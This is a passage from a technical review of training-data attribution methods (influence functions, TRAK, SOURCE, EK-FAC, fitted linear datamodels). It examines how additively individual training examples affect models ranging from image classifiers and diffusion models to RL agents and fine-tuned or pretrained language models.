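*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) replaces the inverse Hessian with covariances between the losses on different examples, computed across many models near the trained one. The method accounts for more of the loss surface's shape and scales to models with billions of parameters. But models near a trained network are a different population from networks trained from new random parameters.

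### One passage in a pretraining run

In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) measured, without any attribution method, how one example affects language models trained from scratch. They trained 32 copies of the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on about 2.5 billion tokens of web text. They used eight seeds, with four runs per seed that were bit-for-bit identical through the first 199 steps. At step 200 of 9,536, they replaced one row of the 256-row batch in three of each seed's four runs. The new row contained a 194-token passage in otherwise fixed text. The fourth run, the twin, kept its original row.

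One passage was about a real person who appears four times in the training data, one was about an invented person, and one was random characters. To isolate what a model learned from one of the readable passages, Speck and Shepard compared the run trained on it with the run trained on the other, since those two rows differed only in the 194 tokens.

Fifty steps later, models that had seen a passage predicted it better than models that had not, by 0.044 nats (a unit of cross-entropy loss) per token for the passage about the real person and 0.039 for the one about the invented person. The difference was in the same direction in all eight seeds. By the end of training, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect it for either passage. For the invented person, the experiment could reliably detect a final difference of 0.025 nats, so an effect as large as the original would probably have been detected.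 For the real person, the threshold was 0.079 nats, so the original effect could have persisted in full without being detected.

The final parameters of a modified run and its twin were still far apart, at 44 per cent of the distance between runs with different seeds. The distance was almost the same whether the row contained prose or random characters. Changing one row early in training makes the runs diverge in a way that has little to do with the row's content, and a fixed-seed comparison counts this divergence as part of the example's effect. The divergence may also make derivatives unreliable for all but tiny changes, although Speck and Shepard did not compute any. The language models in the MAGIC experiments all started from pretrained parameters, so their high scores don't show whether derivatives are reliable in pretraining.

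The experiment covers one model size, one pair of readable passages and one moment of insertion, and no run received two of the passages. Testing additivity in the same way would require inserting both passages in the same run and comparing their joint effect with the sum of their separate effects. This would probably need much larger training groups, since even a single passage's effect was too small to detect by the end of training.

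## Other classifiers, regression, image generation and reinforcement learning

Retraining on random halves of a training set is a much harder test of fixed weights than removing a single passage. Since 2022 researchers have run such tests on many kinds of model, but mostly to compare low-compute attribution methods with one another. The score of a low-compute method is only a lower limit on how well fixed weights can predict. *TRAK* is more informative because it also reports scores for directly fitted weights, on four classifiers.

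### TRAK on four classifiers

TRAK replaces a network with a logistic regression, for which statisticians have had a leave-one-out formula since 1981. It works in five steps:

1. Train a network until it reaches parameters θ\*, then replace its output with the tangent at that point, f(z; θ) ≈ f(z; θ\*) + ∇f(z; θ\*)·(θ − θ\*). Training now amounts to fitting a logistic regression whose inputs are the gradients of the training examples.
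2. Multiply every gradient by the same random matrix. This shrinks it from millions of numbers to a few thousand and roughly preserves the inner products between gradients.
3. Estimate how much each training example i adds to the output on the target z, with the formula φ(z)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Here φ is a shrunken gradient, Φ stacks those of all the training examples, and pᵢ is the probability the network gives to example i's correct label.
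4. Repeat this for several networks, each trained on a different random half of the data, and average.
5. Set the smallest scores to zero. This helped on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet but not on tasks with only two classes.

The method handles many classes by using the log-odds f = log(p/(1 − p)) as the output. The cross-entropy loss −log p then equals log(1 + e^(−f)), which is the loss for two-class logistic regression.

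Step 1 makes the output linear in the parameters but doesn't make it additive in the data. Step 4 partly corrects for this by averaging leave-one-out effects over random halves of the data, which comes close to the average effect that a least-squares weight measures. Park and colleagues chose random halves partly to deal with duplicated examples.

They compared TRAK with linear datamodels that they fitted by L1-penalised regression. The output was the log-odds margin, and the test used the usual 100 random halves with five runs each:

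| Model and data | Training examples | Networks used to fit weights | LDS of fitted weights | Networks used by TRAK | LDS of TRAK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-2 (cats and dogs) | 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.162 | 5 | 0.203 |
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 5,000 | 0.199 | 20 | 0.271 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.3 million | 30,000 | 0.145 | 100 | 0.188 |
| BERT, QNLI | 50,000 | 20,000 | 0.344 | 10 | 0.416 |

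TRAK wins every row at a small fraction of the cost, but Park and colleagues note that fitted weights can overtake it with more computation. The fits in the table are starved of data. To see how badly, suppose that a subset function is exactly additive and that there is no retraining noise at all. Someone who estimates each weight as a difference of averages, from m networks and n training examples, will still get predictions that correlate with the truth at only about

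1/√(1 + n/m)

because the random presence of all the other examples scatters the outputs. That comes to 0.30 for the two CIFAR rows, 0.53 for QNLI and 0.15 for ImageNet. An L1 penalty improves on this when few examples matter, and noise makes it worse. The fitted score of 0.145 on ImageNet is therefore what one might see if the subset function were perfectly additive, and also what one might see if it were full of interactions.

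Only CIFAR-10 has a much larger fit for comparison. The original experiments fitted weights to as many as 300,000 networks, each trained on a random half of the training set. With 100,000 networks, predictions from the fitted weights already had a correlation of 0.32 with the outputs of single networks, or roughly 0.67 with the mean output after allowing for noise. With the same allowance, TRAK's 0.271 becomes about 0.35. So most of the shortfall on CIFAR-10 comes from poor weights, and the same could be true of the other rows.

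The full CIFAR-10 fit used six networks per training example. The same ratio on ImageNet would require training 7.8 million networks, which would take about 260 years on one GPU at the speed Park and colleagues report. On QNLI it would require 300,000 fine-tuning runs and about five years of GPU time, which a well-equipped laboratory could spread over many machines.

BERT's scores are the highest in the table, but they don't show that BERT is closer to additive than the image classifiers. Park and colleagues had removed its last tanh because saturating outputs lowered the LDS. The noise also differs between the tasks. TRAK with 100 networks reached 0.355 on CIFAR-10. Given the noise ratios that Vary and colleagues measured, its correlation with the mean output would be about 0.46 on CIFAR-10 and 0.42 on QNLI.

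Park and colleagues also compared attribution scores directly with fitted datamodel weights. On CIFAR-10, TRAK's scores from 100 networks had an average rank correlation of 0.26 with the fitted weights, counting only training images whose fitted weight wasn't zero. The correlation was 0.03 for influence functions and 0.00 for TracIn. On CIFAR-2, the target images that TRAK predicted well tended to be the ones that the fitted weights predicted well too. This could be because noise and interactions limit all additive methods on the same targets, or because some targets depend on a few training images that any method can find.

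CLIP models learn to match images with captions. The training loss of one image–caption pair includes its similarity to every other pair in the batch, so a pair's effect depends directly on the pairs it is batched with. Park and colleagues took 100 target pairs, removed the 400 training pairs that TRAK scored highest for each (less than 0.5 per cent of the data), and retrained ten times. The similarity between the target image and its caption fell by 0.36, on a scale where 1 is the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of all similarities. Removing the 400 nearest neighbours lowered it by only 0.11. TRAK clearly finds pairs that matter, but Park and colleagues didn't compare the drop with the sum of the scores, so the experiment doesn't test additivity.

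### A prediction can be additive when its error is not

For a regression model, the choice between recording the predicted value and recording its error can decide the answer.

Take a model that predicts the average of the labels it trained on. The training labels are 1, 2, 3 and 6, each training subset contains two of them, and the true value for the target is 3:

| Labels kept | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 1, 6 | 2, 3 | 2, 6 | 3, 6 |
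|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 1.5 | 2 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Squared error | 2.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 2.25 |

Each label adds half its own value to the prediction, so fixed weights of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 3 give the exact prediction for every pair. For squared error, however, the three pairs that contain a given label average 1.17, whether that label is 1, 2, 3 or 6. The best additive fit is therefore 1.17 for every pair, which explains none of the variation. An additive fit also explains none of the variation in absolute error.

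The example is extreme because the four labels average exactly 3, the true value. Swapping one pair for the other two labels flips the sign of the error and leaves its size alone. In general, let b be the model's average error on the target and d the deviation that a particular subset causes. Then

squared error = (b + d)² = b² + 2bd + d²

If the prediction is additive, so is 2bd, but d² contains a product for every pair of training examples. When d follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, fixed weights explain a share 2b²/(2b² + σ²) of the variance in squared error. The share for absolute error follows from a similar calculation:

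| Average error b, in units of σ | Squared error explained | Absolute error explained |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 67% | 73% |
| 2 | 89% | 98% |
| 3 | 95% | 99.9% |

Fixed weights therefore do worst on the targets that the model gets right on average, even though nothing about the training has changed. A simple remedy is to fit fixed weights to the signed prediction, forecast that prediction, and then calculate the error from the forecast.

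### Regression networks

Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, tested regression networks along with image and text models. Their method, SOURCE, is a compromise between influence functions and differentiating through the whole training run. An influence function divides a gradient by the curvature σ of the loss in each direction. In nearly flat directions this gives enormous values, although a training run of limited length could never have moved the parameters that far. SOURCE replaces 1/σ with

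(1 − e^(−ηKσ))/σ

where η is the learning rate and K the number of training steps. With η = 0.1 and K = 100, a curvature of 1 gives about 1 under either formula. A curvature of 0.01 gives 100 for the influence function and 9.5 for SOURCE. The calculation treats gradients and curvature as constant within a stretch of training, so Bae and colleagues usually split the run into three stretches and estimate both from six saved checkpoints.

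Bae and colleagues tested regression on two standard tabular datasets, one for predicting the strength of concrete from its ingredients and age, and the other for predicting the severity of Parkinson's symptoms. The model was a small multilayer perceptron with 128 units per hidden layer, and the output was the absolute error. They trained 100 networks on each of 100 random subsets, so hardly any retraining noise remains in the averages. When the subsets kept half the data, SOURCE had the highest LDS on both datasets, ahead of influence functions, TRAK, TracIn and a similarity measure. They plot these scores without giving exact figures.

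Bae and colleagues fitted no linear datamodel to the regression networks, so their plots don't show how much of the remaining error comes from interactions between training examples. They also measured absolute error, so a low score on a well-predicted target could result from that choice of output alone. A direct fit would need the least compute for regression, because the concrete dataset has only about a thousand examples. The same 10,000 training runs, spread over 10,000 different subsets, would provide about ten runs per weight, compared with six in the original CIFAR-10 fit. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also relied on derivatives in later work on the concrete data, so the best accuracy a linear model could reach there is still unknown.

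Bae and colleagues computed the exact optimum for every training subset, using linear regression on the concrete data and logistic regression on a diabetes dataset. Influence function predictions correlated highly with the retrained outputs at every subset fraction, and the correlations rose as fewer examples were removed, down to a single example. For neural networks, the scores of all methods dropped sharply when only one example was removed. Exact solutions have no retraining noise, so this contrast suggests that noise and unfinished training caused the drop, rather than a failure of small effects to add up.

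The success of linear regression is consistent with the example with four labels. A linear model with a handful of features makes sizeable errors on most targets, while its predictions barely change from one random subset to another. Its average error is therefore many times σ, which makes absolute error almost as additive as the prediction.

Influence functions did worse when models were trained for only a few passes. After three passes on a version of the concrete data with 30 per cent of the targets replaced by random values, influence functions fell behind TracIn, while SOURCE still performed best.

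Bae and colleagues give exact scores for one image task, a multilayer perceptron trained on about 6,000 pictures of clothing from FashionMNIST. These are for random halves and the margin:

| Method | Scores from one trained network | Scores averaged over ten |
|---|---|---|
| SOURCE | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Influence functions | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| TRAK | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| TracIn | 0.20 | 0.21 |

They also tried Feldman and Zhang's difference of averages with 512 retrained networks, and it scored 0.11. It is the only method in the comparison that estimates weights from retrained models, but 512 networks are far too few for 6,000 training images. Even a noiseless, exactly additive function would score only about 0.28. SOURCE's score of 0.53 is better evidence. It means that fixed weights explain at least about 28 per cent of the variance between subsets in a fully connected network, and the true share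 could be much higher.

The tests also cover BERT on QNLI and two other text tasks. SOURCE again did best, but its scores are for a different version of BERT from the one in *TRAK*. This version keeps the final tanh, so its outputs can saturate, and was trained with a different optimiser.

### Image generators

A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. For training, developers blend an image x₀ with random noise ε,

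x_t = √ᾱ_t x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε

where ᾱ_t shrinks from nearly 1 towards 0 as the step number t grows. The network sees the blend and tries to predict ε. Its loss on an image is the squared difference between the real and predicted noise, averaged over steps and draws of noise.

*The Journey, Not the Destination* (2023) brought TRAK and the LDS to diffusion models. Like the original TRAK work, it considers only linear predictors. *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models* (2023) also uses the LDS and describes the sum of a method's scores as an additive proxy for the model's output. *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025) follows the same protocol, with the denoising loss as the output. All three papers use the LDS to evaluate a particular method's scores, not the best fixed weights.

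*Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (2024) uses two tests, the LDS and retraining without the most influential images. It reports that LDS values are higher for held-out real images than for generated images. Users mostly want to explain generated images, so scores on held-out images overstate performance for that purpose. The paper uses the average over retrained models as its target.

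The denoising loss is a squared error, so the example with four labels applies to it. Even if every pixel of the predicted noise were additive in the training data, the loss would contain products of different training examples' effects. These products matter less when the average error is large compared with the variation between retrained models. The average error is seldom near zero here, because no network can fully recover the noise from a noisy image. The loss may therefore be closer to additive than the loss of an accurate regression model.

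A more basic difficulty is that the loss measures how well a retrained model denoises a given picture, while most people want to know what picture the model would generate. *Intriguing Properties* generates images before and after removing the highest-ranked training examples and compares them pixel by pixel and with CLIP similarity. This tests whether a method finds training images that matter, but distances are a poor output for an additive forecast because they aren't additive even when the changes in pixel brightness are. Suppose removing image A makes a pixel one unit brighter and removing image B makes it one unit darker. Each removal alone moves the picture by a distance of 1, but removing both moves it by 0.

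Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Attributing How, Not Just Which*, object more broadly to summing up a picture in one number. If a model generates a watercolour of a dog, one training image may have contributed the dog and another the watercolour style, yet both can get the same score. They propose comparing how the network's internal activity responds to one factor at a time, such as style, during denoising. At each selected step, they give the network the same noisy image twice, once with the instruction of interest and once with a reference instruction that changes only that factor, and record the difference in internal activity. Training images score high when their sequence of differences resembles that of the generated picture.

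They tested this on a model trained with blue triangles, blue circles and red circles, and asked which training images were responsible for the shape and the colour of a red triangle. Of the ten highest-scoring images for shape, 92 per cent were triangles with their method and 34 per cent with TRAK. If the three kinds of image were equally common, picking at random would give 33 per cent.

The objection is reasonable, but it concerns scores that merge several factors, and such scores can still be additive. Suppose one training image adds 3 to a measure of "dogness" and nothing to a measure of watercolour style, while another does the reverse. Averaging the two measures gives both images a weight of 1.5, so the score is additive but doesn't distinguish them. Fitting a separate linear datamodel to each measure would solve the problem while keeping fixed weights. The share of triangles among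 the top ten shows only that the chosen images have the right shape, not how the output changes when they are left out of training.

The red triangle hints at a case where additivity could fail. A model may need blue triangles to learn the shape and red circles to learn the colour. An output measure that is high only for a complete red triangle would then behave like a product of the two groups' effects, even if separate measures of shape and colour were each additive.

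### Agents that collect their own data

Online reinforcement learning has no fixed training set. The agent acts under its current policy (the rule it uses to choose actions), learns from the records of what happened, and then acts again under the new policy. Removing a record changes the next policy, and therefore which records the agent collects later. An inclusion vector can describe the records from the original run, but not the new ones the agent collects after a removal.

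*RL-IF* extends influence functions to this setting. It follows a small change in a record's weight through PPO, a standard algorithm of this kind. Write Δ for the resulting change in the policy's parameters. At each later update,

Δ (after) = A Δ (before) + B Δ (at the start of the round)

The matrix A describes how the change passes through ordinary gradient steps, and it depends on the curvature of the loss. The matrix B accounts for the different records that a changed policy collects. Assuming smoothness and a learning rate that falls over time, the paper proves that leaving out B causes a limited relative error. When the learning rate is small enough, that error grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

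The experiments used two simulated robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, over two consecutive rounds of training. After each removal, the agent collected fresh records with its updated policy. The output was a surrogate for the agent's reward, which rises when the policy makes better-than-expected actions more likely. These are the LDS values:

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| RL-IF | 0.192 | 0.218 |
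| RL-IF without the term for new records | 0.191 | 0.218 |
| TracIn | 0.055 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | −0.031 | −0.063 |

Fixed scores therefore carry some information about retrained agents, but the two RL-IF scores show only that this information explains at least about 4 and 5 per cent of the variance. Noise alone could explain such low scores only if the variance between runs were more than 600 times the variance between groups of records. With 32 runs for each group, even a perfect forecast would then score about 0.2. That much noise is possible when the removals have tiny effects. Otherwise, the shortfall comes from interactions, inaccurate derivatives or both.

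Leaving out B made almost no difference, but two rounds give the agent little time to drift towards different data. The paper does not establish when the effect of new records would become dominant. It reports that in LunarLander, a simple landing game, some records look harmful over one round of training but turn out to be helpful over several. A record's weight thus depends on how long training continues, much as an image's weight depends on the subset fraction.

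Discarding the records with the worst scores still improved training, and the agent needed on average 42.8 per cent fewer rounds of data collection to match standard PPO. Like the removals in CLIP, this requires only that the scores rank the records well.

### The results side by side

These scores come from different outputs, interventions and numbers of runs, so they don't rank the models by how additive they are. Only the first four rows include a linear datamodel fitted by regression, and each of those fits used fewer networks than it had weights to estimate.

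| Model | Output | Intervention | LDS | What was fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-2 | log-odds margin | random halves | fitted 0.16, TRAK 0.20 | linear datamodel, 1,000 networks |
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | log-odds margin | random halves | fitted 0.20, TRAK 0.27 | linear datamodel, 5,000 networks |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | log-odds margin | random halves | fitted 0.14, TRAK 0.19 | linear datamodel, 30,000 networks |
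| BERT without its last tanh, QNLI | log-odds margin | random halves | fitted 0.34, TRAK 0.42 | linear datamodel, 20,000 networks |
| Multilayer perceptron, FashionMNIST | margin | random halves | averages 0.11, SOURCE 0.53 | differences of averages, 512 networks |
| Multilayer perceptron, concrete and Parkinson's data | absolute error | random subsets | SOURCE highest, plotted only | nothing, cheaper methods only |
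| Diffusion models | denoising loss | random subsets | higher for held-out than for generated images | nothing, cheaper methods only |
| PPO agent, Ant | surrogate for reward | random groups of records | RL-IF 0.19 | nothing, cheaper methods only |
| PPO agent, HalfCheetah | surrogate for reward | random groups of records | RL-IF 0.22 | nothing, cheaper methods only |

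## Language models, from fine-tuning to pretraining

Researchers have tested additive predictions on language models mainly by fine-tuning, where every run starts from the same pretrained parameters and training is short. Pretraining starts from random parameters and uses far more text, so few researchers have the compute to repeat it thousands of times. People therefore infer most of what they believe about the effects of individual pretraining documents from experiments that use less compute.

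### Fine-tuning GPT-2 on WikiText-2

The most common test uses the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters:

1. Cut the WikiText-2 articles into 4,656 training blocks of 512 tokens.
2. Draw a random half of the blocks.
3. Fine-tune GPT-2 on that half for three passes, starting from its published parameters.
4. Record the loss on each of 481 held-out blocks, summed over the tokens.
5. Repeat for many random halves and compute the LDS of each attribution method.

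The blocks don't follow article boundaries, and a long article can fill several neighbouring blocks that share names and facts. A random half of the blocks rarely omits all of such an article, so the test provides little evidence about the effect of deleting it.

Retraining takes the most compute, so researchers share the results. Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026), in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs Through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, scored every method against the same 100 random halves of the training data, using losses from a public software package. Vary and colleagues released a larger collection, with 400 random halves and 20 runs on each. Sharing makes scores easier to compare because every method is tested on the same outputs, with the same noise.

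In the comparison by Heo and colleagues, EK-FAC did best among the methods that can handle models with billions of parameters. It is an influence function with an approximate Hessian. The exact Hessian would have 124 million rows, so EK-FAC treats each layer separately and builds the layer's matrix from two much smaller ones, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. It then uses the gradients of whole examples to correct the curvature along each direction.

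In the experiment by Vary and colleagues, EK-FAC reached an LDS of 0.464 with scores averaged over ten models, close to an earlier figure of 0.468 for the same setup. Converting 0.464 to a Pearson correlation and allowing for retraining noise gives about 0.50, so fixed weights explain at least roughly a quarter of the variance in a typical block's loss.

MAGIC's scores near 1 on GPT-2 don't conflict with this, because they came from much smaller removals and a fixed seed. *Bergson* (2026), which introduces a software library for attribution, repeated that fine-tuning setup with 50 targets and 400 retrained models. Its scores for MAGIC, SOURCE and EK-FAC were comparable to the published ones. It also describes the small constant that MAGIC adds inside Adam's square root as a sensitive setting, so MAGIC's scores may depend on details of the optimiser.

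None of these GPT-2 experiments fits weights by regression, so we don't know how well the best fixed weights would predict. Finding out would take no more computing than Vary and colleagues have already used, but their 400 random halves are too few to estimate 4,656 weights. Even if the subset function were exactly additive, weights estimated from those halves by differences of averages would give predictions with a correlation of only about 0.28 with the true values. If each of their 8,000 runs had used a different half, the correlation would be about 0.74, and a well-chosen penalty might raise it further.

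Their data also contain weak evidence of interactions. An exactly additive function of a random half is very nearly a sum of independent terms that each take one of two equally likely values, so it has slightly thinner tails than a normal distribution. On WikiText-2, Vary and colleagues found excess kurtosis, a sign of heavier tails, and it grew as they averaged more runs. Retraining noise is an unlikely cause, since averaging would have reduced it. Fixed weights can't produce heavy tails when each subset is half the data, so some blocks' losses probably involve interactions, though we can't tell from the tails how much of the variance these explain.

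### Storing one bit per coordinate

Heo and colleagues wanted to compute each training gradient once and reuse it for every later target. An uncompressed GPT-2 gradient takes 162 megabytes per block, so they compress it in three steps:

1. Project the gradient onto the EK-FAC directions with the most curvature, and divide each coordinate by the square root of its curvature plus a small constant.
2. Use principal component analysis to find the combinations of these coordinates that capture most of the training gradients.
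3. Keep only the sign of each resulting coordinate, plus one number per layer for their average size.

The method applies the first two steps to the target's gradient, takes the inner product of the result with the stored signs, and scales it by the stored sizes to get the attribution score.

At 96 kilobytes per block, this method had a higher LDS than any rival compression method had at 1,536 kilobytes. At 384 kilobytes, its LDS came close to that of uncompressed K-FAC, a simpler relative of EK-FAC. Heo and colleagues plot these scores but do not give exact figures.

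The third step, keeping only the signs, changes the results surprisingly little. Across the training blocks, the one-bit scores had a median correlation of 0.89 to 0.92 with the 16-bit scores, and the additive predictions for random halves correlated equally strongly. The same step can ruin the predictions of other methods. For one version of a competing method called LoGra, the correlation at 96 kilobytes was −0.36, so the one-bit predictions tended to go in the wrong direction.

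They also applied the method to OLMo 2, a family of openly released language models, at sizes from 1 to 32 billion parameters. Retraining these models many times would have taken too much compute, so they checked whether the compressed scores ranked 1,000 training conversations in the same order as EK-FAC. To justify this check, they returned to GPT-2 and compared 28 versions of the attribution methods. Across these versions, the LDS had a rank correlation of 0.95 with agreement with EK-FAC on the top 20 examples, and 0.84 with agreement over the whole ranking. The top of the list may matter more because a few large weights can dominate a sum. This is good evidence about GPT-2, but they didn't test whether EK-FAC itself predicts retraining on OLMo 2, so matching its rankings is not evidence about additivity there.

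In a second retraining test on GPT-2, they removed the 50 to 300 training blocks with the highest total scores for 50 held-out blocks. Perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) rose more when they removed the blocks ranked highest by their method than when they removed those ranked highest by the other compression methods. They didn't compare the size of the rise with the sum of the scores.

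### Why a pretrained start might help

There is a plausible reason to expect fine-tuning to be more nearly additive than training from scratch. Suppose a model takes one gradient step on example A and then one on example B, with learning rate η. Starting from parameters θ₀, it ends up at approximately

θ₀ − η∇ℓ_A − η∇ℓ_B + η²H_B∇ℓ_A

where the gradients and B's Hessian H_B describe the losses at θ₀. The two middle terms are additive. The last term appears only if both examples are present, so it is an interaction, and it shrinks with the square of the learning rate. A short fine-tuning run with a low learning rate might keep all such terms small. Training from random parameters usually moves the model much further, which gives interactions more chance to build up.

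This remains a hypothesis, which none of the GPT-2 experiments tests directly. Starting from pretrained parameters doesn't guarantee additivity, since even linearised networks can have interactions, and the lower retraining noise in fine-tuned models isn't evidence of it. A direct test would involve training one architecture from both starting points on the same random halves, fitting weights to each set of outputs, and correcting both results for noise.

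### Losses, log-odds and answers

The choice of output matters for language models too. For a single token with probability p, a small rise in the log-odds lowers the loss by 1 − p times as much. Here are three rises of the same size:

| Log-odds of the correct token | Probability | Fall in loss | Most likely token |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 to −4 | 0.2% to 1.8% | 1.98 | probably wrong before and after |
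| −1 to 1 | 27% to 73% | 1.00 | correct afterwards, perhaps wrong before |
| 4 to 6 | 98.2% to 99.8% | 0.02 | correct before and after |

When a model assigns a token low probability, the loss changes almost one for one with the log-odds, so if one is additive, the other nearly is. The loss hardly changes with the log-odds once the token's probability is close to one. This saturation may matter little when losses are summed over a block of ordinary text, because hard-to-predict tokens contribute most of the total. It matters much more if the target is a fact that the model has learned thoroughly.

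A generated answer is harder to predict with an additive model than the log-probability of a fixed answer. Suppose three documents each add 2 to the log-odds of a correct one-word answer, which are 5 with all three present. Removing one leaves 3 and removing two leaves 1, so the model still answers correctly. The answer can change only when all three are removed. A longer answer is correct only if every token is correct, so its probability is a product of token probabilities. The log-probability of a fixed answer is easier to predict because it is a sum over tokens, but it can't be used to determine what the model would write instead.

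The GPT-2 experiments above record the loss. They don't fit weights to the log-odds of the same retrained models, so it isn't clear how much the choice of output would change the result for ordinary text.

### Repeated facts and misleading look-alikes

Real text repeats facts in many forms. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how this repetition affects attribution in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, varying one property of a training set at a time. They fine-tuned the four-billion-parameter language model Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, which it couldn't have learned in pretraining.

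In one task, the facts were about 50 new functions, each of which always returns one fixed value. Each function had between 1 and 50 differently worded documents about it, and the model was then asked for a function's output in a format that none of these documents used. An attribution method had to rank the documents about that function above all the others. A second version added a "distractor" for every real document, a short line that copied the question's format and ended in the right value but described a different function.

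The table shows recall, the share of a fact's N documents that a method placed in its top N:

| Method | 1 document | 10 | 50 | 1, with distractors | 10, with distractors | 50, with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| EK-FAC, modified | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.89 |

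BM25 is a standard search formula that matches words and never looks at the model.

Yu and colleagues trace the failures to the way a document's score combines its tokens. Only a few tokens state the fact, and averaging over the whole document dilutes their contribution. Averaging also favours short documents such as the distractors, which had only 12 tokens. In TRAK, the factor 1 − p increases the distractors' advantage. It was about 0.17 to 0.20 for the distractors, which the model predicted poorly, and 0.007 to 0.009 for the real documents, which it had memorised. TRAK thus gave a distractor roughly twenty or more times the weight of a real document.

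Their modification computes the training documents' gradients from the log-odds instead of the loss, which removes the factor 1 − p, and averages only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens. It worked less well on a second task, in which the model learned rules for sorting objects by their properties. It raised EK-FAC's average recall on that task from 0.19 to 0.55, while BM25 scored 1.00.

The collapse with repeated facts may occur even when a method estimates effects correctly. If 50 documents teach the same fact, removing any one of them may have almost no effect, as with the two duplicates, so correct estimates for single removals would barely distinguish them from unrelated documents. The benchmark counts this as a failure because the 50 documents together are the only source of the fact. But this doesn't establish what removing 10 or 25 of them would do, which is where redundancy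 would make fixed weights inaccurate.

### Finding a source and predicting its removal

Yu and colleagues also ran an experiment that shows how far retrieval and retraining can diverge. They fine-tuned mT5-small, a model with 300 million parameters, on about 1.56 million examples made from sentences in encyclopedia abstracts. Annotations record which examples state each fact. The team picked 50 facts that the model had got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards, then removed 11,522 examples, which is the number annotated for those facts. They retrained from the pretrained parameters and measured the fall in accuracy on the 50 facts:

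| How they chose the examples to remove | Share of annotated examples removed | Fall in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| annotations | 100% | 9 |
| BM25 | 76% | 15 |
| TRAK | 13% | 8 |
| TRAK, using log-odds | 24% | 40 |
| EK-FAC | 17% | 30 |
| EK-FAC, using log-odds | 27% | 44 |
| EK-FAC, log-odds and top ten tokens | 28% | 46 |

Removing every example annotated as supporting the facts had a small effect. Removing the examples EK-FAC selected had a much larger effect, although they included at most about a quarter of the annotated ones. The first two rows average three retraining runs and the others eight, but the standard errors are at most 5 points, so noise doesn't explain the gap. Park and colleagues had found the same pattern when they compared BM25 with TRAK on this dataset.

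One reason is that a model can learn a fact from text that nobody has annotated as stating it. Another is that examples can matter without stating the fact. For instance, a sentence about one person's birthplace may help teach the model to answer questions about birthplaces in general. Consistent with this explanation, removing the examples that EK-FAC with log-odds selected also lowered accuracy by 15 points on other facts of the same kinds, while no set of removals changed accuracy on unrelated facts by more than 4 points.

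A method can therefore find the supporting documents perfectly and still fail to predict how the model will behave when retrained without them. It can also predict this well but retrieve poorly, so a low retrieval score doesn't prove that its weights are poor. Even the retraining results don't test additivity, because Yu and colleagues didn't compare the falls in accuracy with sums of scores. They also removed examples for all 50 facts at once, so some of the fall in accuracy on one fact may have come from removing examples chosen for another.

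Log-odds may succeed partly because of redundancy in the training data. The factor 1 − p gives little weight to a document that the finished model already predicts well. If the other documents on the same subject were missing, the model would predict that document less well and learn more from it. Dropping the factor might therefore bring the scores closer to each document's effect when many of the related documents are absent. Yu and colleagues don't test this, and attribute the improvement to the tokens that the loss suppresses.

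### Small models as stand-ins for large ones

Developers often test training data on a small model and assume that a large one will respond the same way. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, checked this by pretraining language models of several sizes, up to 760 million parameters, on ten datasets and comparing their losses on six test sets. Six of the datasets came from natural sources, including Wikipedia, books and scientific articles, and automatic selection methods produced the other four.

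Datasets that gave small models a low loss generally did the same for large ones. This held for models with 57 million parameters, which used 1/175 as much compute as the largest. It held even on some tasks where the small models' accuracy was no better than guessing, probably because the loss can improve well before the most likely answer changes.

The smallest models, which used 370 times less compute, agreed less well with the large ones on SQuAD and TriviaQA, two sets of factual questions. Khaddaj and colleagues say in the introduction that models this small tend to predict large ones poorly, but in an appendix they describe the correlation as still very strong and only slightly weaker on some tasks. On individual test examples, the 57-million-parameter models agreed closely with the large models for most of HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, but less well for SQuAD. Small models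 can therefore match the average loss of large ones well while matching the loss on particular examples poorly.

If a small model's loss were additive in its training documents, and a large model's loss were a linear function of the small model's, the large model's loss would also be additive. But the experiment doesn't test whether the small model's loss is additive, because it never compares the effect of combining two sources with the sum of their separate effects. The linear relationship also comes from ten very different datasets. Switching from Wikipedia to code changes a model far more than swapping one random half of a corpus for the other, so the correlation could be high even if small and large models responded differently to individual documents.

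Khaddaj and colleagues tested individual examples only for image classifiers, not for language models. They used TRAK scores from small ResNets to predict the outputs of a large one after training on random subsets of ImageNet. TRAK scores from networks a thousand times smaller reached an LDS of 0.19, compared with 0.21 for those from the large network itself. The TRAK scores therefore transfer well across network sizes, but both LDS values are low. Khaddaj and colleagues attribute this to imperfect estimation methods and retraining noise.

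### Choosing documents with estimated weights

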